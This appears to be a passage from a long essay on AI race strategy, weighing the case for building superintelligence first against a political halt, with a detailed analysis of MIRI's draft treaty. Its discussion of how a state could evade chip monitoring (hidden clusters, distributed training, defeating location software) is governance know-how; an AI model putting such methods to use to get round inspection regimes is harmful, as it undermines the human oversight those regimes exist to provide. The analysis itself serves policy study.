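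The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports the first part of this argument, since a leader with twice the lead can take twice the safety precautions without falling behind. A lead also protects against a rival who won't cooperate on any terms. Aschenbrenner's fear about the alternative is reasonable too, because a government that used superintelligence to entrench its rule might be impossible to remove.

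Anthropic made a similar case in 2026, arguing that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape the rules that govern it. In its view, democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power, and their main task is to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. A country can lengthen its lead by speeding up or by slowing its rival down, for example with export controls on chips. Slowing the rival is less dangerous, because speeding up leaves everyone less time to work on safety.

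Ordinary safety measures may reduce that lead very little. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that their effect on the race is "so small that even the sign is uncertain". If so, a government can't reasonably use China as an excuse for rejecting basic safety rules. A long pause, however, could eliminate the lead.

The main weakness in Aschenbrenner's plan is that the United States doesn't seem to have the lead the plan requires. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has narrowed from 12–14 months to about two or three, despite tighter export controls. Other estimates average about seven months, still less than the year or two he wanted.

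The leader must also be willing to use its lead to make AI safer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues it always is, because a team gains nothing by winning by more than it needs to. A real government or company might prefer to use the time to get further ahead. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has said it intends to pursue global AI dominance but has shown little concern about alignment. They also think Aschenbrenner never explained how the United States would persuade China to accept an American safety regime, or disarm China, without unacceptable consequences. And they warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power within the United States.

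Efforts to gain a lead can also make the rival more hostile. If the lead grows from 0.3 to 0.4 but enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 50%. Export controls could have this effect, although nobody has measured how much hostility they add to what would exist without them.

Sharing alignment research would be less likely to provoke a rival. No state benefits when another loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a selfish reason to help the others avoid it. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when, as Rendall and colleagues note, it gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

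## May one group take this risk on everyone's behalf?

A careful company can defend building advanced AI without public permission only if its work reduces a risk that people would face anyway. The company has strong motives to believe that its work does this, whether or not it does. Even if the company is right, nobody has authorised it to decide for the billions of people who would suffer from a mistake.

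### The unilateralist's curse

Good intentions don't stop one group from taking a bad risk for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who could each do something that affects everyone, such as publishing a discovery that might help someone make a biological weapon. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each acts only if they think the benefits exceed the harm. Some overestimate the benefits and others underestimate them, but it takes only one person to publish, so the most optimistic person decides for all of them.

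As with the 72 AI projects, small chances add up. If five people each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. For ten people, it is 65%. It is also 65% for five people who each face two such decisions, and AI companies have to decide again with each new model.

The same thing happens at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. The problem can arise even if nobody is selfish and people's estimates are not too optimistic on average.

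One historical example closely resembles the build-first argument. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He decided to tell nobody, and other physicists may have done the same. When war broke out, he came to believe that the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues and started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak up.

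### How to correct for it

The simplest remedy is for people who could each act alone to share their evidence and reasoning first. But people often still disagree after a full discussion, and sometimes sharing the information is itself the dangerous act. AI companies also have commercial reasons to keep secrets.

Another remedy is for each person to allow for the curse. One person's decision to go ahead changes the outcome only if everyone else declines, so each person should ask what they would believe if everyone else had declined. Suppose a project is as likely to be good as bad, and each of five people judges such projects correctly 90% of the time. Someone who thinks the project is good, without knowing the others' views, can be 90% confident that it is. If the other four independently think it is bad, the chance that it is good falls to about 0.1%. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So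 Cursed* makes the related point that people who understand the curse suffer less from it. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can do the full calculation, but anyone can ask why other informed people have declined.

The last remedy is for members to follow the group's decision even if they disagree, which Bostrom and colleagues summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". They could defer to existing laws and institutions, hold a majority vote, or, if they can't communicate, imagine how such a vote would go. With five people who are each wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote goes wrong less than 1% of the time, compared with 41% if any one of them can act alone.

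The result of a vote depends on who takes part. Limiting the vote to those able to act usually makes the voters easy to identify. But some people may be unable to act because they thought the project was a bad idea and never developed the means, so excluding them favours the optimists. A vote among the heads of frontier developers would have this flaw, because it would exclude everyone who thought such companies too dangerous to start.

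### How far the curse applies to AI

An AI company can reply that it is not the only one going ahead. This is fair if the company joins an existing race and stays behind the leaders. It is less convincing if the company trains a more capable model than anyone else has, because at that moment it is the most optimistic actor. But if a rival would train a similar model two months later, the leader's decision mainly affects those two months.

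Bostrom and colleagues also assume that an action has the same value whoever takes it, which the build-first argument denies. Its defenders think a careful company's superintelligence would be safer than a careless one's. But each potential builder then has to estimate how much more careful it is than its rivals, and those who overestimate this most are the most likely to build. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic may have been right to start new labs, but people who wrongly thought themselves safer than the existing labs would have done the same.

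The curse can also block good actions. If a beneficial treaty needs the approval of five governments, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty has a 41% chance of failing. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council each have a veto of this kind. So the reasoning that counts against a lone builder also counts against a halt that requires everyone's consent. A company that declines to build has no such veto, because others can still build.

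A more general objection is that people who defied their peers have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends such unilateral action in general. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that outsiders might have voted for Ellsberg's leak. His case is also a poor precedent for building superintelligence, because he gave the public information it could use to make its own decision, whereas a company that builds superintelligence may leave the public with no decision to make. The historical record is also limited to mistakes that people survived.

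### The objection from consent

Most people have had no say in whether anyone should build superintelligence, and many experts consider the danger substantial. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), cites a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences. In it, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at everything. Even a 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths.

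Consent to a shared risk can't require everyone's agreement, because any one person could then veto it. Drivers, airlines and power stations put people at risk without asking each of them. A legislature or regulator usually decides how much of this danger is acceptable, and voters can replace the politicians responsible. But no legislature has decided what chance of extinction an AI company may impose.

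Companies can partly answer this objection by publishing their policies and explaining their reasoning. But *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the principles that govern AI behaviour, argues that transparency and serious thought are no substitute for democratic authorisation. The same is true of safety policies such as Anthropic's, which a farmer in Kenya can read but cannot vote on.

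Knowing more about AI also does not give a company the right to decide for everyone. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) examines whether a superintelligence could legitimately govern people, using several theories of political authority that also apply to human experts. The philosopher John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Daniel Viehoff accepts that some people know more than others but denies that this entitles them to rule. Hélène Landemore argues that a diverse group of people who deliberate together can outperform individual experts. Her claim seems doubtful for technical questions, such as whether an alignment method works. It is more plausible for questions about how much risk is worth taking to cure diseases sooner, since AI researchers have no special knowledge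 of what other people value.

The build-first side can reasonably reply that staying out also exposes people to a risk they didn't choose. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careful company stays out and 18% if it takes part. Nobody consented to either risk, but nearly everyone would prefer 18%. Similarly, a passer-by may give first aid to an unconscious stranger without asking, because the stranger would almost certainly want help.

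That comparison also limits what the company may do. A passer-by should know that the treatment helps, and should step aside when a doctor arrives. Likewise, a company that takes part because no public authority has acted should help to create one and then obey it. It loses this excuse if it lobbies to keep such an authority weak. It also needs good evidence for the two percentage points, beyond its own estimate of how much good it does.

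A political halt would also affect people who hadn't consented, including sick people who might have benefited from faster progress. A government has a better claim to make that choice for its own citizens than a company does. It has no such claim over foreigners, so a joint decision by several governments would be more legitimate than one government's.

### "Someone else would do it"

Philosophers discussed this excuse decades before AI companies used it. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart, Bernard Williams describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and can't find work, and the strain on his wife is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The older man points out that if George refuses, the job will go to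 someone without such scruples, who will probably pursue the research more zealously.

Utilitarians judge an action by how much it adds to everyone's well-being. They belong to a wider group called consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results. On the facts given, a utilitarian would tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly.

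In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Williams thinks this answer is wrong for George. He objects to the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. George's opposition to such weapons is part of what his life is about. If he must drop it whenever someone else's plans make that useful, their plans determine how he lives. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* explains that integrity here, rather than honesty or clean hands, means a person's ability to act on their own deepest commitments and not merely as a means to the best total result.

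Williams thought that integrity can be outweighed. In his other example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim should probably accept. But he also wrote that if Jim refused and the captain said "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying, "like most who use that phrase". Similarly, a rival company that builds dangerous AI is responsible for doing so, even if a careful company could have built advanced AI first.

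Defenders of building first may compare themselves to Jim, who does something terrible to prevent something worse. But the captives understand the offer and beg Jim to accept it, while nobody has asked AI companies on humanity's behalf to take this risk. Jim can also be nearly certain of what will happen. In a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams accepts that the more horrible an action is, the more likely its intended benefit has to be. A company that might cause human extinction would need very strong evidence that it was preventing something worse, and nobody has such evidence yet.

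### Glover's answer

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) takes the consequentialist side, but argues that a weapons scientist can't show that accepting a job is harmless just by pointing out that someone else would take it. A scientist who refuses might find more useful work, while the person who takes the job might have had no interest in doing anything useful. Refusing on principle can also make weapons research slightly less respectable, and it lets the scientist campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite.

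Some of these effects, which Glover calls spirals, grow. For example, when a few people stop supporting a political party, others see less point in voting for it, and its support falls further. Spirals can make one person's choice matter more than it seems to, although it is hard to predict when one will start or how fast it will grow.

Glover also rejects the idea that a harm too small to notice doesn't count. He imagines 100 bandits who each steal one bean from each of 100 villagers' plates. No villager would notice losing one bean, but together the bandits take everyone's lunch. Each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, which is one whole lunch. Similarly, if ten AI companies together raised the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, each could say that its own contribution was hard to detect, but an equal share would still be one percentage point, or 80 million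 expected deaths.

This reasoning works best when each company's work adds to the harm. It is less useful when another company would fully replace the one that stopped, because then the total harm stays the same. Glover accepts that there can be such cases, and that an unknown scientist with a large family, no other prospects and no influence on colleagues might be right to take the job.

Glover suspects that people who refuse anyway may care too much about their own virtue. If Jim said that he couldn't bring himself to shoot, Glover would see an admirable trait that was too strong in him. But if Jim said that he had read an article by Bernard Williams and had to preserve his integrity at the cost of nineteen lives, Glover would think he deserved the criticism.

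Williams replied that this criticism fits only people who act to protect their self-image. Someone can refuse to make weapons because they care about the victims. He added that utilitarians can be self-indulgent too, if they care more about being good utilitarians than about the people they are supposed to help. A founder who enjoys being the responsible person who saves the world is open to the same criticism.

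### How an AI company differs from George

Williams thought that George was too obscure for his choice to influence anyone. A frontier developer does influence others, because it attracts investment, trains staff who later leave for rivals, and shows what is possible. It also makes it more believable when the next company says that the race would happen without it. MIRI's draft treaty notes that Musk has given this reason for taking part.

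Every rival can use this excuse. Suppose five companies would each stop if the other four did. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would change little, but the "someone else" each one worries about is the other four. Anyone who relies on the excuse should therefore be willing to stop when the others verifiably do, as Anthropic has said it expects it would. The excuse is stronger when a rival would continue whatever the others did.

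George would also reduce the harm by being less enthusiastic than his replacement. A careful AI company can't do much good that way, because it needs highly capable models to do its research and influence the field. It is more like an outstanding weapons chemist who hopes to make the laboratory safer while helping it discover more powerful weapons.

In one respect the company has a better case than George. His laboratory does only weapons research, while an AI company can also work on alignment and make products that help people. Glover's method counts all of this. A consequentialist should therefore support a careful company if it lowers the total risk by enough, after counting the effects of the people it attracts to the field and the competitors it encourages, and should otherwise want it to stop, however good its intentions.

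A defender of integrity would not let that calculation settle the matter. Someone deeply committed to not endangering others can refuse to build superintelligence even if their refusal slightly raises the risk. But someone whose life's work is making AI safe could join a careful company for a similar reason. This helps explain how Coxon could leave Anthropic while Hubinger, who agreed with much of what Coxon said about the danger, stayed. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) notes that Williams gives little advice on how to decide beyond consulting one's commitments, and that utilitarians would ask whether those commitments are worth having. Integrity is more useful for deciding whether to work at an AI laboratory than for deciding whether governments should allow the laboratory to exist.

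### Judging one's own case

The unilateralist's curse occurs even when nobody is biased, and bias makes it worse. If self-interest raises each actor's chance of wrongly going ahead from 10% to 20%, the chance that at least one of five does so rises from 41% to 67%.

People who run AI companies have many reasons to be biased toward building first. Building frontier models can bring them wealth, fame, interesting work and power, and if the build-first argument is right, they may be morally right to accept all of these. They can be biased and still believe the argument sincerely. People who found it unconvincing were less likely to start or join such companies, so people in the industry tend to agree with each other. A majority vote within the industry would not correct this bias, because voting works best when people make different mistakes.

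None of this shows that the argument is wrong, and its opponents can have interests too. A lagging company may want the leader to slow down, and a campaigner may have a reputation to protect. But the builders' interests are a reason to trust some of their claims more than others. Outsiders can measure the lag, but they can't easily check a company's belief that its presence makes everyone safer, so they should give that belief much less weight.

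A company could reduce the problem by saying in advance what evidence would make it stop, and letting outsiders judge whether that evidence had appeared. Anthropic tried to do the first in its original policy, but it could rewrite the policy and did. Individuals can apply a similar test to themselves. Rotblat left the bomb project when he stopped believing in his reason for joining. Someone who joined an AI company only because of a reckless rival should be able to say what they would do if the rival slowed down.

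### Power for whoever succeeds

The better the careful company solves the alignment problem, the more power its unelected leaders could have over everyone else, which is awkward for the argument that it should build first.

Rivals can each use this danger as a reason to hurry. A company that distrusts its competitors' leaders will want to reach superintelligence before they do, and so will a government that distrusts a foreign one. Each thinks it is the one most to be trusted with that power, but they can't all be right, and outsiders have little way of knowing which of them is.

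A company's leaders might sincerely promise to share control once the dangerous period is over. But they would decide when it was over, and by then perhaps nobody could make them keep the promise. The public would be safer if an outside body could overrule the company before it had a superintelligence. So a company that wants people to trust it with this work should give up some control while others can still hold it to the agreement.

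## What would a political halt require, and could it stop determined violators?

A political halt would require the United States and China to stop their own developers, let inspectors monitor nearly all the world's AI chips, and restrict research that makes AI training cheaper. If both countries committed to it, the halt could probably stop companies, small groups and most other states for at least a few years. It could not reliably stop either country from cheating, and it would get harder to enforce every year unless the limits on research worked.

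MIRI first released the most detailed plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. The plan's main limits are the same in MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 and in the conference version of July 2026.

### The terms of MIRI's draft

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to other countries. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, which could act only if every member agreed. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and keep the rules up to date. In an emergency, its director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

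The draft's compute thresholds apply to the total number of calculations in a training run:

- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers must show the technical body their code and data, use only approved methods, and get permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10²², anyone can train a model without permission.

MIRI chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A training run of 10²⁴ calculations costs roughly a million dollars. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 500 times as many to train Grok 4. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ calculations. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

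Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a registered facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² calculations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small unregistered cluster could exceed the upper limit only very slowly. Countries would have 120 days to find and register every larger cluster, although MIRI's own timetable allows up to two years for the smallest. Owners could keep their chips, and most large data centres could stay where they are. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to a registered facility.

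The draft would ban or supervise research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, reduces the computation it needs, lets people train it across scattered sites, or improves AI chips. The ban would cover teaching and publishing as well as experiments. To enforce it, officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in companies that previously developed frontier models.

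Any member could request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so China or the United States could block inspections on its own territory. MIRI partly makes up for this by having each of the two countries gather its own intelligence on the other. A veto would also look suspicious, though it wouldn't reveal what was at the site.

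Enforcement would normally start with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, members could use cyberattacks, seize chips or, as a last resort, bomb AI facilities. A country could leave the agreement with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. The remaining members could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence.

MIRI would keep the halt in place until the danger had passed, which it thinks could take decades. One sign that it had passed would be that alignment researchers had been solving problems for years. MIRI doesn't expect governments to accept all this at once, and suggests that the United States and China start by exchanging information and notifying each other of large training runs.

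### How would inspectors find a violator?

A secret project has to hide enough chips for long enough to train something dangerous. The table shows how long training would take with different numbers of H100s, and how hard MIRI thinks the chips would be to find. The times for 10²⁴ FLOP are MIRI's, and those for 10²⁶ FLOP, nearer the scale of current frontier models, are 100 times longer.

| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁶ | How hard to find |
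|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Very difficult |

MIRI calls its assumptions about chip speed optimistic, and a real project might take two or three times as long as it estimates. Either way, secretly training a model with 10²⁶ operations would currently require thousands of chips, and a data centre that size is hard to hide.

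Satellites and electricity records are most useful for finding the largest sites. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need at least seven megawatts before cooling. Transmission lines, cooling equipment and waste heat are visible from above. But MIRI considers satellite images unreliable for finding 1,000 chips and doesn't expect them to reveal 100. A government could also hide chips in a building that already uses a lot of power, such as an aluminium smelter, so MIRI suggests sending inspectors to smelters.

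Sales records can reveal smaller clusters, because very few companies make advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. The records are less useful once smugglers have resold the chips. MIRI thinks smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. China also makes some AI chips itself. A government planning to cheat could falsify its suppliers' records before anyone began checking them.

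Software that reports a chip's location might catch careless private owners, but an owner could refuse to install it, and a capable state could probably defeat it. Informants are harder to guard against, because a large project needs researchers, electricians and cooling engineers, any of whom might talk. The draft offers informants and their families asylum, and MIRI rates informants as very useful for checking on other countries, whatever the size of the cluster. But a government can choose loyal staff and threaten their relatives. People are also less likely to inform if they think their country is the only one taking sensible precautions against a cheating rival.

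Inspectors would also have to check what the registered chips were doing. Training a model usually requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one does, so slower cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Inspectors could also repeat some of the declared work and compare the results. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could probably verify what happens in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would put monitoring hardware in data centres and use a jointly checked facility to analyse the results without exposing private data. Checking AI in mobile devices such as weapons would be much harder.

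Governments may not have a few years to prepare. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes simpler measures that might take about a year to install. The article estimates that developers would then need at least another year to find ways around them, unless AI sped up their research. Until the measures were ready, governments could station inspectors in data centres or have owners switch off their chips. Switching the chips off is easy to verify, but it also prevents their use for anything else.

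Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of how long a secret project could stay hidden. The record of other weapons is discouraging. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after promising not to. AI violators would not need years if they had enough chips. If a secret project had a 50% chance of exposure in any given year, the chance of catching it during a four-month training run would be only about 21%, compared with 88% for a three-year run. Building the data centre would lengthen the period in which the project could be detected, so inspectors would do best to look for unusual construction and purchases before training began.

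Some chips would certainly escape monitoring. MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would remain unmonitored in member countries, and hopes this would be too few to matter. That depends on the chips staying scattered, because even 10,000 could complete a training run of 10²⁶ calculations in about four months if one project collected them all. A violator might instead try to link 625 clusters of 16 chips without moving them, which MIRI examines in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). Unmonitored chips would gradually wear out, but MIRI knows of no good estimate of how quickly.

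### Training that needs fewer chips each year

A fixed limit on computation gets weaker as researchers learn to train equally capable models with fewer calculations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ calculations. The ban in MIRI's draft begins at about a hundredth of that amount.

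How quickly that gap would close depends on the rate of improvement. MIRI's draft uses an older estimate of threefold a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated about sixfold. The same month, MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the rate might be as high as sixtyfold for developers catching up with a capability that others had already reached. If the gains continued at a steady rate, the computation needed to match a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would fall as follows:

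| Efficiency gain per year | Time to fall to 10²⁴ | Time to fall to 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

If the number of chips needed falls sixfold a year, a violator who needs 10,000 hidden chips today would need 1,000 in about 15 months and 100 in 2.6 years. Inspectors would probably find a cluster of 10,000 chips but miss one of 100. *Is a pause enforceable?* suggests that every such policy may have a "breakdown point", where training runs become too small for governments to police.

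Matching today's models would not in itself be a disaster, because the draft would let people go on using them. The danger is that the same progress brings much more capable systems within reach. Suppose, for illustration, that building superintelligence with today's methods would take 10²⁸ calculations, though nobody knows the real number. With sixfold gains a year, the requirement would fall to 10²⁶ in 2.6 years, and 10,000 hidden chips could perform that many calculations in about four months.

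The technical body could keep lowering the thresholds, but at some point it would have to monitor ordinary computers. MIRI doubts that this is possible and considers it morally undesirable. That is mainly why it would restrict research as well as chips, even though it generally dislikes banning research. It also worries about sudden breakthroughs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, and another such advance might come with little warning.

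Limiting chips would only partly slow research. According to MIRI, an early study found that researchers had developed about two-thirds of recent innovations with less computing power than 16 H100s provide. The list of approved training methods should help, because a violator couldn't openly test a new method in a large run on registered chips, but it wouldn't prevent tests on hidden chips.

MIRI would therefore also watch the researchers. The top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. MIRI's "gut" estimate is that progress would slow to about a third of its current rate if the best 500 people stopped. At that rate, the fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ would take 7.7 years instead of 2.6. So even an imperfectly enforced ban on research could delay that fall by several years, if MIRI's guess is roughly right. MIRI admits that it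 hasn't yet found a good definition of restricted research or settled on a way to verify the ban.

The plan also depends on people doing most of the research. When MIRI wrote about secret projects in November 2025, it didn't think AI was driving progress yet, but it warned that verification would get harder once that changed. A year later, leading developers were using AI for a growing share of their research. A secret project that relies on AI needs fewer experts, which leaves inspectors with fewer people to interview and fewer potential informants. The draft also allows registered chips to run existing models, so a country could have those models look for better training methods. Inspectors would then have to check what the models were being used for, as well as whether anyone was training a new one.

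MIRI thought its agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but warned that delay could make it less effective. Some of that delay has already happened. A MIRI researcher's paper for a 2026 workshop, listed in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), discusses how states might lose the option of governing AI at all if they wait too long.

### Countries that refuse to join

MIRI accepts that a halt among cautious countries could make matters worse if reckless ones continued. Its main answer is to deny them chips. If the United States, China and their allies all took part, no outside country could realistically produce the most advanced chips, and members would neither sell chips to outsiders nor let them train large models on rented chips. Poorer countries that joined would get technical help and access to supervised computing. Countries that refused to join would face sanctions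 and restrictions on selling AI services to members.

Researchers might move to such countries to continue their work. The draft would bar members' citizens and companies from helping with banned research anywhere, and researchers who did so could be arrested. MIRI also proposes paying former AI developers to do safer work, so that a government trying to recruit them would have to offer more.

A reader of MIRI's proposal raised the case of a Latin American drug cartel that buys chips and recruits researchers. MIRI replied that governments could respond much as they do to terrorists who want weapons of mass destruction, by stopping smuggling and recruitment. This is plausible for now because a cartel would struggle to acquire thousands of chips and recruit people who know how to use them. MIRI's answer would be much less reassuring if a dangerous training run needed only a hundred chips.

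In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no government would want to build superintelligence if it understood that doing so meant its own death. They suspect that people who expect defections are imagining leaders who see a 95% chance of wealth and power and only a 5% chance of killing everyone. Many determined actors fit that description, and such a leader might also distrust anyone who tried to correct those figures while asking the country to give up its chips.

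To stop leaders who remain unconvinced, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on threats from a powerful coalition and, if necessary, military force. This could work against a country with a few vulnerable data centres and no strong allies. It would be far more dangerous against a nuclear power, and no coalition could simply overpower both the United States and China. The halt therefore depends on both countries wanting it, or at least preferring it to a race with each other.

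### War, surveillance and abuse of power

MIRI hopes that explicitly threatening force would make using it unnecessary. Members would agree not to treat a justified attack on an AI facility as aggression, but a country outside the agreement would have made no such promise. Members could also attack before the Executive Council had decided whether the attack was necessary. If their intelligence was wrong, they might start a war over a harmless data centre. MIRI requires attacks to be proportionate and bars members from using them to seize territory or change a government, but the council would enforce these limits after an attack, when a war might already have started.

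Inspectors can check chips mostly by visiting industrial buildings, but checking research requires watching people. Carlsmith thinks that the surveillance needed to rule out secret work on improving AI algorithms with high confidence would quickly become "extremely scary". A government could use the same powers against dissidents or commercial rivals. In the United States, a ban on publishing research might also conflict with the right to free speech.

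MIRI concedes that the draft creates opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but argues that the current course is worse because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This is a good reply if a halt prevents that outcome. If the halt fails, people could have both the surveillance and the superintelligence.

The Executive Council is also very powerful. The United States and China could together amend the treaty for every member, and other countries could make recommendations but not block the change. MIRI limits vetoes so that the coalition can respond quickly, which makes sense in a technical emergency. But the arrangement would give most of the world's population little more say over AI than it has now, and a joint decision by two governments is only a modest improvement on decisions by a few companies.

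The agreement might also reward cheats, since a violator could keep improving while everyone else stood still. Assuming a yearly rate of improvement close to MIRI's threefold estimate, Carlsmith calculates that a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could reach a paused leader's level in a little over two years. A project with a hundredth would take about four and a half. If the rate were sixfold, the times would fall to about 1.3 and 2.6 years. Progress might slow during a halt because fewer people would be working on it, but countries that complied would still have reason to worry about violators catching up.

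This worry could lead countries to run secret research programmes as a precaution, even if none of them wanted to break the agreement first. Because the draft leaves existing chips in place, a country that expelled the inspectors could start training almost at once. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might force a violator to spend a decade rebuilding, but everyone would lose the benefits of existing AI. MIRI mentions a compromise in which the United States and China could each permanently switch off the other's chips. Both would have to trust that nobody could trigger the switch by mistake or use it as a weapon.

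### How long could a halt last?

Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could probably prevent anyone from building world-ending AI for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer, mainly by controlling chips. Research is hard to restrict, which he sees as a serious and possibly insurmountable obstacle to a halt lasting decades. He is comparatively optimistic about governments controlling companies at home, because a government can investigate its own citizens far more easily than a rival's.

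He also expects political will to change as AI affects more people's lives. He cites the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million personnel, as an example of what countries can do when they feel threatened. The war shows that governments can make such an effort, but AI would have to alarm them almost as much as an invasion, preferably before it had done comparable damage.

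A halt of a few years would be enough only if people could use the time well, and much of the disagreement about how long it must last is about who, or what, can do the research. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that today's humans can solve alignment, so they want to increase human intelligence first and have the enhanced people work on the problem. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on changes to biological brains. He would rather use AI systems to speed up alignment research, which might produce results before a halt broke down. MIRI considers that a gamble, because the early AI systems doing the research might be misaligned or not capable enough to solve the problem.

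Carlsmith argues that delaying for a few years would do more good than harm. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1% annual chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Even if safe superintelligence would end both dangers, he estimates that delay is worthwhile if each year reduces the risk from misaligned AI by enough. The minimum is between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending partly on how much weight one gives to future generations. The first years of a delay could easily achieve this, but later ones might not, so he opposes waiting for near-certainty of safety before resuming.

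Resuming development after a halt would create another problem. A national regulator can examine a company's secrets and approve its next model without passing those secrets to competitors, much as aviation regulators approve aircraft. But an international regulator would need staff whom both the United States and China trusted with their most valuable technical secrets. If the secrets leaked, the leading country would lose its advantage and illegal projects might learn from them. The problem doesn't arise during a complete halt, because nobody is asking for approval to build anything more powerful.

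### Slowing down until 2040

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a plan in July 2026 to slow development rather than stop it. According to Axios' *First look*, the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 through a verified agreement between the United States and China, as part of a deal among all the major powers. Companies in several countries would continue slowly towards superintelligence and disclose "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work. The plan's six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen.

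The plan allows continued development, so alignment researchers could keep learning from more capable systems. It also makes trusting an international regulator less of a problem, since companies would already have disclosed most of their secrets. But this openness would also help violators, who could copy the published methods and ignore the agreed pace. MIRI would restrict the spread of such methods, which would make violations harder but would also make it harder for outsiders to see what researchers are doing.

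The slower route would still require strict limits on chips and research. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year until 2040, the same result would take about 1.6 million times fewer calculations than it does now. Any threshold would become useless unless governments kept lowering it or slowed the research. Companies may find Larsen and Kokotajlo's approach easier to accept than a ban, but it would need to hold for more than 13 years, much longer than the few years Carlsmith considers reasonably achievable.

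### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a way to restrain AI without a treaty. They expect a state that sees a rival trying to dominate the world with AI to sabotage the rival's project, secretly at first, then by attacking its data centres if necessary. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from seeking dominance. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

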